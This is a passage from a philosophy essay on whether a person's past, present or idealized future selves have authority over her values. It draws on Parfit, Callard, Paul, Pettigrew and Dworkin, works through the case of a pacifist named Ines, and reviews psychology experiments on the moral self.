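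This makes the choice look arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits that he has not fully worked out his view. He thinks such choices need not be like picking between two identical objects, since the person making them is rarely indifferent. Someone whose values change over time faces a further difficulty, because she may choose differently at different ages. If Ines decides at sixty to trust her own experience, her decision may guide the rest of her life, but it does not bind her twenty-year-old self. Only her younger self could give that experience authority over the values she holds at twenty, by agreeing in advance to defer to it.

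### Yudkowsky on distance

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together, but only where their extrapolated wishes agreed. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. It is still useful for thinking about how far an idealized self is from the actual person.

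In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A Fred who knew this would ask for box B, and he is so similar to the actual Fred that people simply say Fred wants box B. Now suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone asks him what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and his answer could depend on how those years went. Yudkowsky asks whether the present Fred would even recognize these future Freds, who would have rejected many of his people's beliefs.

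Yudkowsky measures distance by how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once the wish was explained. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible, as Carlsmith finds the giant Joe's ideal world. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should stop at a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should not claim to be doing what he wants.

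This scale measures understanding better than it measures disagreement. Ines at twenty could understand the case for attacking an army before it crosses a border, perhaps well enough to explain it, and still be appalled. More education would not necessarily bring her closer to agreeing. An idealized self can therefore be distant from a person because it uses concepts she lacks or because it holds a view she rejects.

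Yudkowsky would give distant selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose humanity's very distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Such a prohibition is a sensible precaution when the forbidden act is irreversible, but it can also do harm, as it would if Ines's distant self forbade peacekeepers to protect a camp and could not explain why.

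### A path to the idealized self

An idealized self is hypothetical, and the actual person need never become it. Ines at sixty is a real woman who has lived through forty years of changes, but she is far from fully informed. To combine the advantages of both, suppose someone could describe ten thousand lessons that would turn the present Joe into the giant one, and show that Joe would endorse each when he came to it. The giant Joe might then seem to have the authority he lacked when he simply appeared.

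The description would make the giant Joe less of a stranger by showing how his values could grow out of the present Joe's. It might also show that Joe at each stage could justify himself to Joe at the stage before. But Shemmer's condition requires a justification that the actual person could accept, or that someone he has reason to trust could understand. Joe might trust the person he would be after ten lessons, who might trust the person he would be after twenty. But trust, like endorsement, is not transitive, so this would not give the present Joe a reason to trust the giant Joe.

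There might also be many such paths. If the order of the lessons matters, Joe could endorse every step on each of two paths and end up with opposite values, so his endorsement could not decide which values were his. He also hasn't actually endorsed any of these steps. A woman who would have sold her house for a certain price has not sold it if nobody made her an offer. Similarly, Joe's hypothetical approval of a change may be evidence about what he values, but it does not commit him to the result.

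The description does let a person inspect the path before taking it. Suppose Ines at twenty reads an accurate account of her next forty years, including her reasons for every change. She might accept her later view of the refugee camp and reject her later view of striking first. Her later view of peacekeepers would then have authority for her because she approved of it at twenty. She could give the same approval to a conclusion a stranger reached in an afternoon, so the authority would not come from the small steps. Joe cannot inspect his destination this way because he would not understand it. He could only approve the method of getting there and decide how much to risk on it.

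A describable path has a stronger claim to authority when every step corrects a mistake by the standards the person started with. If Ines at twenty wants above all to prevent deaths, and each lesson teaches her something true about how to do so, she can judge the last conclusion by the same aim as the first. That conclusion could then have authority for her even if it was far from her present opinions. But actual experience rarely corrects beliefs without changing anything else. A year in a civil war could teach her that armed peacekeepers save lives and also make killing bother her less.

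## Value change within a life

The idealized self is hypothetical, but nearly everyone acquires values in adulthood that they lacked as a child. People take up a religion or lose one, become parents, or come to love music that used to bore them. Unlike Gandhi, who changes by taking pills, they often work hard to bring these changes about. If a person can be the author of her own change of values, that might give her a claim to the new values as her own.

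### Strawson's dilemma

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a puzzle about such changes from Galen Strawson's attack on moral responsibility. Suppose a woman acquires a new value. If it follows from values she already held, she has only worked out what they implied and has not really changed. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or through outside influence, so although she has changed, she did not change herself.

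For example, a woman who values her health learns that exercise would improve it, and begins to value exercise. If she has always despised exercise, she has to give up either her contempt or some of her concern for health. If she gives up the contempt because health matters more to her, her old values determined her choice. If nothing in her old values determined it, her choice was arbitrary. She might point out that reaching this conclusion took years and changed how she lives. Callard replies that this only moves the puzzle back to how she came to value health. If we keep asking how she acquired each earlier value, we eventually reach her infancy, when she could not choose values at all.

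The dilemma affects whether Ines's later views have authority for her younger self, as well as whether she is their author. If those views followed from the values she held at twenty, they would have authority for her at that age, though she might be surprised to learn what she was committed to. If they didn't follow, it is hard to see where their authority would come from.

Harry Frankfurt's work suggests that people make a desire their own by endorsing it. He compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes the craving would not move him to take it, while the willing addict approves of his addiction. Both may take the drug, but only the willing addict identifies with his desire.

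Endorsement works less well for values, because people use their values to decide what to endorse. Callard imagines a person with exactly three values. If this person asks whether the first is worth having, she will favour it, since it is one of the values she judges by. She could ask whether someone with only the other two should adopt it, but she is not that person, so she cannot use the answer to decide what to do. She might also notice that one value fits badly with the others. For example, a woman may find that concern for her appearance gets in the way of her independence. She may then conclude that she ought to care less about her appearance, but she will still care about it.

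An example in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) shows how endorsement can still lead to change. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he disapproves of how strongly he holds this value and would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that if he spends time with his friend Gail, his preferences will gradually become more like hers. But he would still be acting on a wish he already has, so Strawson's dilemma would apply to that wish too.

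Frankfurt's account also provides little basis for deciding which of a person's successive outlooks should prevail, because Ines identifies with each outlook while she holds it.

### Acting for values one does not yet grasp

Callard thinks the dilemma overlooks how people come to love music, food or philosophy. A woman hears a performance that moves her and suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. She takes a class and tries to please the teacher. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out and see a movie, and pinches herself to stay awake once there. A music lover would do none of this. Callard calls this behaviour aspiration, because it makes sense only as a way of becoming a music lover.

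The aspirant has what Callard calls a proleptic reason. Part of it appeals to the person she is now, as when she promises herself a chocolate bar for sitting through an opera. She will fully understand the rest only once she has acquired the value. She already has some sense of what she is after, so she is not acting on a whim.

Callard explains how this avoids the dilemma by separating two requirements. The standards that apply to the earlier and later selves must be connected, and the later self must have a value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self always has authority over the later one. Joseph Raz describes authority this way when he compares adopting a goal to making a promise, which gives one's later self a new reason to act. On Callard's account, the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to live up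 to it. An aspirant hopes that the person she will become would approve of her, rather than approving of that person in advance.

Callard's account does not require the future to cause the past. The student's present desires cause her to go to class, as in any other explanation of action, and the later self only provides the standard for judging whether those desires were good ones. The value of music alone does not provide this standard. Pinching oneself in a concert hall is normally a sign of not appreciating the music, and it counts as a response to music's value only because of the kind of listening it is meant to lead to.

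Not every change of direction involves aspiration. Jean Hampton describes an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked in Silicon Valley, took an MBA and got a job on Wall Street. Then he quit and went to clown school. Hampton admires him for becoming the author of his own life, but Callard points out that he had little to learn, since he had known for years what he wanted. An aspirant doesn't yet know what they want and needs help from people who do.

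Ines had less idea than either of them how her values would change. She accepted armed peacekeepers because she wanted to protect refugees, and she supported sending weapons because she wanted to help an invaded country. She was never trying to become someone who regards war as one instrument of policy among others. Callard considers a similar view, in which each action has a separate reason and the change of values is only the combined result of the actions. She rejects it as an account of aspiration because it leaves out what the actions are for, but it describes Ines very well.

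Ines at sixty therefore can't claim that her younger self was reaching for these values without fully grasping them. In Callard's account, the earlier self looks up to the later one, but Ines at twenty would have been appalled by the woman she became. She did make the changes herself, however. Callard contrasts the ship of Theseus, where each new plank must match the old one, with the philosopher Otto Neurath's imagined boat, which its sailors must rebuild at sea. They may turn a rowboat into a trireme, as long as they do the work from on board. Ines rebuilt herself in this way, but that doesn't show that she was aiming for the values she ended up with.

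Some of her changes could still have been aspirational. If she joined the relief mission partly because she suspected that people who had lived through a war understood something about violence that she didn't, her new opinion of peacekeepers would have some authority for her earlier self, much as if she had agreed in advance to defer to it.

Aspiration is not always a safe guide either. Because an aspirant cannot judge her own progress, she relies on people who seem to appreciate the value already. A cult recruit may likewise sense something important, distrust her present understanding and imitate more advanced members. If we judge her conversion by the standards of the person she becomes, it will count as a success. Callard explains how people can change their own values, but they still need some other way to decide whom to rely on.

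### Choices that transform the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with changes that can follow from a single decision. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it changes what she values or how she sees herself. Becoming a parent is often both. A woman deciding whether to have a child cannot fully imagine what it would be like for her, and having the child may change the values she used to decide.

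In Paul's best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that they love their new lives and that no human could understand. They are sincere, but they now judge those lives by a vampire's tastes.

Pettigrew has faced such a choice himself. He writes that he struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. He knew that if he adopted, he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike. But he had seen some of them become parents and start to prefer time with their children, without liking their friends any less.

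This creates a problem for policies that rely on people's approval afterwards. "Nudges" steer people's choices without forbidding any options, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend those that leave people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that Paul and Sunstein worry about nudges that lead to personally transformative experiences. People may approve of such a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

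People can also judge their past choices too harshly in hindsight. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the finished book disappointing and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. She will regret her choice either way, so she cannot tell from her regret which choice was wrong.

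Paul suggests that people can decide by asking whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. This is a reasonable way to think about parenthood. It is less helpful to a pacifist who expects an experience to make her comfortable with killing, since she may object to the person she would become no matter how curious she is. Pettigrew would treat a person's ignorance of her future values like any other uncertainty and estimate probabilities from evidence such as other people's experiences. Paul replies that someone who decided this way would be choosing her life from statistics about other people instead of from her own point of view.

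Taking small steps avoids much of Paul's problem. Ines at twenty-seven could probably imagine thinking that peacekeepers may shoot to protect a camp, and at thirty-six she could imagine supporting arms shipments. But at twenty she could not have imagined what it would be like to advise a defence ministry and find pacifism childish. Each decision could be well informed even though she could not have made an informed decision about the whole change at the start.

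### Who directs the change

Nora Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how it happens rather than by whether the new values are good. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She holds that legitimacy depends largely on self-determination, meaning that the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. A man who suspects there is something valuable in jazz and spends weeks listening attentively meets this standard, unlike a woman who comes to love jazz because a cult has used drugs and coercive persuasion on her.

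The ability to stop is a better criterion than endorsement because manipulators can produce endorsement. But it can't be necessary. New parents can't stop the change in their values partway through, and few people would call their love for their children illegitimate. It may be enough that they freely began something they knew they couldn't reverse.

Savage (2023), in *What Matters in Survival*, goes further and makes self-direction part of survival itself. She starts with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies pleasant but illusory experiences for life. Someone who enters it keeps her whole psychology, yet many people recoil at the idea. Savage's explanation is that the person inside can no longer direct her life, because she cannot act on her surroundings and has false beliefs about them.

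Savage then imagines a patient with a fatal brain disease who has two options. Technicians could transfer her entire psychology, about 2,500 terabytes of data, to a storage unit too cumbersome to move, and she could still communicate by projecting thoughts onto a screen. Or they could compress her psychology to fit inside a cloned body. She would lose some memories and desires but could live an active life. Savage uses the choice to contrast full psychological continuity with autonomy, which Savage considers essential to what matters in survival.

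People might prefer the cloned body and recoil from the experience machine only because they want a better life. Someone can think life in the machine is terrible and still believe that the person inside is there. Savage's view would not settle Ines's case anyway, because she directs her own life throughout.

Most of Ines's changes also seem legitimate by Ammann's criterion, since she could have left the relief mission or turned down the job at the ministry. If they are, nobody wronged her by changing her values. But a person who leaves a cause freely, for her own reasons, may still no longer be someone who can speak for it.

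### The Russian nobleman

In one of Parfit's most famous cases, a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia tries to guard against such a change. In several years he will inherit vast estates. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man asking for her consent as only his "corrupted later self".

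She promises. By middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

Parfit thinks most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from commitments they made to him, whatever he said beforehand. Suppose a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. This does not hold when something clouds a person's judgment, as when a smoker begs for a cigarette after making a friend promise to refuse. But nothing clouds the nobleman's judgment. If his wife accepts the usual view of promises and still thinks she is bound, she must believe that, in some sense, the man releasing her is not the man she made the promise to. She may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married.

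Parfit concludes that her view is understandable, and that dividing her husband's life into successive selves may describe her beliefs and emotions better than simply saying that he is the same person. Historians similarly divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. Parfit warns against taking such talk too literally, and does not conclude that the young man has died. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), which contains an earlier version of the case, he adds that reductionism makes such claims more plausible but does not entail them. Nor can people appeal to past selves to escape blame whenever it suits them. If someone says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, others can reply that it was him.

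Parfit also says that talk of successive selves suits only sharp breaks, and that when connectedness declines smoothly, we should speak directly about its degree. Such talk therefore fits Ines poorly, and perhaps the nobleman too, since his ideals fade and there may have been no day on which the middle-aged cynic replaced the young socialist.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the case becomes much more complicated once we apply its principles consistently. Parfit suggests that a promise may bind only the self who makes it. But the young man is giving away an inheritance that will go to his later self, so he seems to be binding someone else. After twenty years or so, his wife will also have changed and may no longer be the self who promised. Even if she is, her husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to the whole man, not only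 to the socialist in him, so he may keep some right to release her. Beck adds that if losing his ideals amounts to death, she is his widow, whereas the document gives the power of consent to his wife.

Beck's point about the inheritance is good, but it does not apply to Ines's trust, because she already owned the money she set aside at twenty. The nobleman was giving away land he did not yet own, so his later self can complain that someone else disposed of his property. Ines's later self can complain only that her younger self did not leave her more.

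Beck's other points mainly count against the idea that a new self has replaced the old one. The wife could accept that her husband is the same man and still deny that he now speaks for the young socialist he once was. She would then have to give up the usual view that a person of sound mind can always waive a promise made to him. Her reason for making an exception would be that he asked for the promise to protect his ideals from this change of mind.

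### Advance directives in dementia

In middle age, the nobleman understands what he once wanted and rejects it. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to do either. People can prepare for this by writing an advance directive, which states how they want to be treated if they lose the ability to decide.

Ronald Dworkin discusses such directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her regularly, reported that she said she enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump from day to day. She painted much the same picture again and again, and loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening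 illness she might contract after developing Alzheimer's.

Dworkin distinguishes between two kinds of interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as Margo's enjoyment of her sandwiches. Critical interests concern what a person believes makes her life good as a whole, such as raising her children well or keeping her independence. Dworkin argues that autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their critical interests. Margo can no longer form a view about these, so her earlier view should stand. Treating her might give her more happy days, but it would violate her autonomy and might make her life as a whole worse by her own standards.

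In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues for prioritizing the present patient's interests. She says many people take life a day at a time and care less about its overall shape than Dworkin supposes. People who sign directives may know little about what dementia will be like for them. A competent patient can reconsider a decision when she learns more, but someone with advanced dementia cannot. Dresser thinks it wrong to let a contented patient die of a treatable illness because of a decision she no longer understands.

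Dworkin needs to assume that Margo is still the woman who signed the directive, since otherwise the signer would have been deciding about someone else's life. Dresser points out that theories like Parfit's might challenge this assumption, because so few psychological connections remain. But her main argument doesn't depend on those theories, because she holds that Margo's present happiness matters even if Margo is the same person.

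Several theories of identity support Dworkin's assumption. On the biological view, Margo survives because she is the same living organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marya Schechtman's view that individuals like us persist by living a single human life, and that how others treat us is part of that life. Relatives name a baby and sing to her, and may still dress and visit her when she has severe dementia. They are caring for one individual, even though neither the baby nor the patient has the mental capacities Locke required of a person.

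Identity alone does not give the directive authority, since a decision Ines made at twenty to refuse medical treatment would not bind her at sixty. Dworkin holds that an earlier decision stands only if the person did not change her mind while competent. Because Ines reconsidered many times, whereas Margo lost the ability to do so, Dworkin's argument would not support the young Ines against the older one, or the young nobleman against his middle-aged self.

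The distinction is less clear in milder dementia. Agnieszka Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that some patients can still value things though they can no longer plan their lives. They may take pride in what they do, or feel that they would be wrong not to care about something. Besides pleasures and pains, such a patient has present values that compete with her earlier ones.

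Dresser's objection is most persuasive when a directive would deprive a happy patient of a simple treatment, because the patient would bear the consequences. It would not apply to a directive that left Margo's savings, after paying for her care, to a cause she had supported. The earlier Margo can have authority over her savings without having the same authority over a later self who can still enjoy her life.

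### Weighing past, present and future selves

The arguments so far have mostly asked which self should prevail. Pettigrew proposes that all of them should count. He treats someone whose values change as a group whose members disagree, and borrows methods that economists use to combine the preferences of different people. Each self assigns a utility, or numerical value, to every possible outcome. The person then takes a weighted average:

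U(outcome) = w₁u₁(outcome) + w₂u₂(outcome) + … + wₙuₙ(outcome)

Each u is the utility one self assigns to the outcome, and each w is the weight given to that self. The weights add up to 1. If she is unsure what will happen, she multiplies the combined utility of each outcome by the probability she now gives it, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. Drawing on Parfit, he argues that people should give more weight to selves with whom they are more closely connected. People who do this don't have to abandon their values as soon as some other set would be easier to satisfy.

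Suppose Ines, at twenty, is deciding whether to restrict her trust fund to the cause of peace or let her older self decide how to spend it. To keep the example simple, she considers only three selves and correctly predicts their values. The numbers are invented.

| Utility of | Ines at 20 | Ines at 40 | Ines at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted trust | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Unrestricted trust | 2 | 7 | 10 |

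If all three selves have equal weight, the unrestricted trust wins. But suppose Ines measures connectedness by shared values, and scores herself 1 now, 0.4 at forty and 0.1 at sixty. Dividing each score by the total, 1.5, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, and with these the restricted trust wins easily.

| Weights | Restricted trust | Unrestricted trust |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.67 | 6.33 |
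| By shared values (1, 0.4, 0.1) | 7.73 | 3.87 |
| By all psychological links (1, 0.8, 0.7) | 5.28 | 5.84 |

The last row counts memories, skills and habits as well as values. Ines keeps many of these, so her later selves get more weight, which reverses the choice again. To weight her later selves by connectedness, then, Ines must also decide which connections matter. When the question is whose values should guide the money, shared values seem more relevant than shared memories of school.

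The result also depends on when Ines makes the calculation. If at sixty she rates her connections by shared values, giving her present self 1, her forty-year-old self 0.4 and her twenty-year-old self 0.1, the unrestricted trust scores higher, 8.67 to 1.73. A dishonest lawyer could charge her at twenty to restrict the trust and again at sixty to remove the restriction. Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes a person irrational.

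He also thinks people can owe something to their past selves when they benefit from sacrifices those selves made. Ines at sixty has the money only because she did not spend it at twenty. But to make her favour the restricted trust, this obligation would have to raise her younger self's weight from 0.07 to more than half, assuming the other two selves kept their relative weights.

All these calculations assume that the selves use the same scale. If Ines at sixty scored everything out of 100 instead of 10, her scores could dominate the result without her caring any more about the outcome. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to how different selves' utilities might be compared.

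The main objection, which Burri (2022) argues in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, is that the theory offers limited practical guidance because suitable weights can make almost any choice come out best. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do so now, but he knows that after he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If weights follow connectedness, he should commit to the charities.

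Burri then imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She wants portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. The same weights would tell her to commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. (In Pettigrew's 2018 draft, the older Fernando wants to give the money to his children, which makes the moral comparison less one-sided.)

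Parfit has a related reason to doubt that connectedness should decide the matter. He imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, and of all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the resulting person, but he would welcome the change. He concludes that the value of one's relation to a later person depends both on connectedness and on what one thinks of that person's features.

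Pettigrew's theory can accommodate both points, since Ines may adjust the weights for any reason she finds convincing. She relies on her present judgment if she raises a later self's weight because she already admires its values. But if she raises it because those values are morally better, whatever she thinks of them now, she is asking which values are right rather than whose they are.

Averaging can also produce a result that none of her selves would have chosen. Suppose Ines could restrict half of the trust, and her three selves gave this option 6, 6.5 and 7. With equal weights it scores 6.5 and beats both alternatives, although at each stage of her life she preferred one of them. This may be a fair way to divide an inheritance between people who disagree, but the older Ines would be wrong to say that she had wanted it all along.

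## Experiments and surveys

Under Pettigrew's proposal, the weight Ines gives her later selves can depend on whether she counts only shared values or also memories and habits. Psychologists have studied a similar question by describing someone who loses a memory, a taste or a conscience and asking ordinary people whether this is still the same person. Most people give moral traits more importance than memories, but researchers disagree about how to interpret these answers.

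### Moral traits and memories

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online experiments with American participants. In the first, a man called Jim has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Some participants read that he was unchanged afterwards. Others read that he could no longer recognize objects, had lost all his desires, had lost all his memories from before the accident, or had lost his conscience. All participants then rated whether the patient was "still Jim", from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could not recognize objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his desires or his memories. Only the loss of conscience moved the average past the neutral midpoint, to 4.8.

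The other experiments varied how the change came about:

| Scenario and measure | Participants | Moral traits | Memories | Other personality traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue replaced (1–7, higher means less "still Jim") | 148 | 4.8 | 3.7 | not tested |
| Pill removes one trait (0–100% changed) | 209 | 60.7 | 39.2 | 51.8 |
| Soul enters a new body (1–7, higher means the trait goes with it) | 318 | 4.7 | 4.2 | not tested |
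| Reincarnation (how often people chose the trait as the one that survives) | 118 | 73% | not tested | 27% |
| Forty years of ageing (0–100% change to the true self) | 79 | 62.3 | 36.1 | 45.3 |

The average gap between moral traits and memories was about one standard deviation of that gap across participants in the pill and ageing experiments, and about half a standard deviation in the soul experiment.

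In the pill experiment, some memories mattered much more than others. Participants thought that losing memories of commuting to work would change a person by 22 per cent, and losing cherished memories of time with parents by 53 per cent. The figures were 19 per cent for being unable to recognize celebrities and 69 per cent for being unable to recognize loved ones. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that people care most about the parts of the mind that affect relationships. Few of these participants would have counted every connection equally, as Parfit's definition of connectedness does.

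These participants were all judging imaginary people. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) instead asked relatives about real patients. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, 248 relatives took part. The patients had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral behaviour, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Moral damage was the main predictor of whether a patient seemed to have become someone else, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia therefore disrupted perceived identity the most. On this evidence, Margo's family would probably still have seen her as herself. But the study is correlational, and relatives whom a patient had hurt might have been readier to say both that his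 morals had declined and that he had become someone else.

Ines changed her mind about war, on which decent people disagree, but she kept her conscience, unlike the people in most of these cases. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) compared widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, with disputed ones, such as those about abortion. Participants thought they would change more if they lost their memories or a widely shared moral belief than if they lost a disputed moral belief or a preference. They also expected changes in shared beliefs to damage their relationships more, which helped to explain the difference. So people would probably find Ines's support for arming an invaded country much less disruptive than a new indifference to suffering.

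### Changes for the better and for the worse

In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia tested whether people's judgments of identity depend on whether a large change in someone's morals is an improvement or a decline. In one version of his story, a kind railway worker called Phineas becomes cruel after an iron spike goes through his head. In the other, a cruel Phineas becomes kind. To make clear that he was asking about numerical identity, Tobia had two characters disagree about the case. Art thinks that Phineas has changed in some respects but is still the same person, while Bart thinks that he is not. Participants used a seven-point scale to show whether they agreed with Art or Bart.

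Knobe reports in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that when Phineas became kind, participants tended to say that he was still Phineas. When he became cruel, their average answer was near the midpoint. The amount of change is the same in both stories, since one reverses the other.

Tobia suspected that this effect also influences how readers respond to Parfit's Russian nobleman. He explains in LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* that the nobleman not only changes a lot but also changes for the worse. He therefore compared the original story, in which a young man loses his egalitarian ideals, with one in which he loses bad ideals. Participants were more inclined to say that the later man was someone else when he had lost good ideals. Readers who sympathize with the nobleman's wife may therefore be reacting partly to his loss of good ideals, and might feel less loyalty to a young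 reactionary who grew into a socialist.

*Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same asymmetry in six experiments with 3,620 American participants. In the first, Jim either became addicted to drugs or recovered from an addiction. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how much he had changed at 74 when he became addicted and 65 when he recovered, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The second experiment found no difference. When Earp and colleagues repeated the first with more people, the difference shrank to 0.19 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant.

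The results were clearer when the stories described what a drug did to someone's character. In the third experiment, Jim seemed more changed when a recreational drug made him unreliable than when giving it up made him dependable. The reverse happened with medication, because in that story he improved when he started taking it and got worse when he stopped. A preregistered fourth experiment, with 1,178 participants and five different characters, found the same pattern:

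| What happened | Effect on character | Judged change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Started a recreational drug | worse | 77 |
| Stopped a recreational drug | better | 68 |
| Stopped medication | worse | 73 |
| Started medication | better | 64 |

Earp and colleagues attribute this to a belief in a "true self" that is good. Someone who improves seems to reveal this self, while someone who gets worse seems to leave it behind. When the fourth experiment asked about the true self directly, the direction of change accounted for about 40 per cent of the remaining variation in answers, compared with 5 per cent for judgments of identity. Participants still rated people who improved well above the midpoint for change, so they thought these people had changed, but in the right direction.

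### Changes people want for themselves

People may judge their own changes differently. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked 292 Americans to imagine changes in 40 of their own characteristics and rate each change from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). When the direction of change was unspecified, changes in moral characteristics averaged 63 and changes in memories averaged 26. Across all the characteristics, improvements averaged 27 and declines 50.

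Expectations also made a difference. In a second experiment, with 299 people, a decline scored 72 if participants had expected the trait to stay the same, but only 39 if they had expected it to get worse. A third experiment asked 310 people which traits they wanted to improve and which they wanted to keep as they were:

| Imagined outcome | Trait they wanted to improve | Trait they wanted to keep |
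|---|---|---|
| It improves | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| It stays the same | 32.8 | 14.0 |
| It gets worse | 67.8 | 74.3 |

People judged a change they wanted to be about as compatible with being themselves as keeping a trait they wanted to keep. When they wanted to improve, they judged staying the same to be more disruptive to their identity than changing. This fits Callard's account of aspiration, in which people partly understand themselves through what they are trying to become.

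This is the closest these experiments come to testing endorsement, and it suggests that people's approval of a change affects whether they see the later self as their own. But participants had to imagine that a trait would "improve", and they presumably judged this by their present values. Ines might therefore say at twenty that she would hardly be herself with the values she holds at sixty, and still feel, as she makes each change, that it leaves her fully herself.

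Most experiments on identity describe a change that is sudden and unchosen, such as a brain injury or an accident. The pill experiment and the stories about starting and stopping medication are partial exceptions, since people may choose to take a drug. In the ageing experiment, participants imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when the friend was 25. Becoming racist scored 74 per cent and becoming more honest 61, while starting to like classical music scored only 36. People therefore seem to treat moral change as more important than other change even when it could have happened slowly. But participants learned only what the friend was like at 25 and at 65, not whether he had approved of the changes in between.

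None of these experiments describes a chain of small changes that the person approves one at a time. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe raises the related question of whether Gage would have seemed more like the same man if he had embraced his new character. Researchers could test Ines's case directly by telling one group her whole story, including her reason for each change, and telling another group only how it began and ended. If the first group found her much more like her younger self than the second group did, the steps would be affecting people's judgments.

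### How much values really change

Molouki and Bartels also found that people expect their morals to be stable. Of the moral characteristics that participants put on their lists of expectations, 59 per cent were on the list of traits they expected to stay the same, compared with 14 per cent of the memories.

People may be too confident that their values will stay the same. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. People generally predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the past one. Older people reported less change than younger ones, but they too expected to change less in the future than they had in the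 past.

Quoidbach and colleagues checked whether people might predict their future changes correctly but exaggerate their past ones. They used a survey that had measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart. The actual changes were close to what people remembered and larger than what they predicted. But the check covered only personality, so exaggerated memories could still explain part of the result for values.

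Studies that follow the same people show a good deal of stability over shorter periods. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found high rank-order stability, meaning that people who cared more about tradition than others at the start usually still did at the end. Rank-order stability can hide a shift that everyone shares, since a whole population could become less traditional without anyone's rank changing. A small change over three years could also grow into a large one over forty if later changes went in the same direction.

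High stability from year to year is therefore compatible with Ines's history. If she is like the people in the study of predictions, she would underestimate at twenty how far her values would move. That makes it risky for her to leave the trust unrestricted on the assumption that her older self will roughly agree with her. The same error would be a problem for Pettigrew's method, which requires her to estimate what her later selves will value.

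### What "not the same person" means

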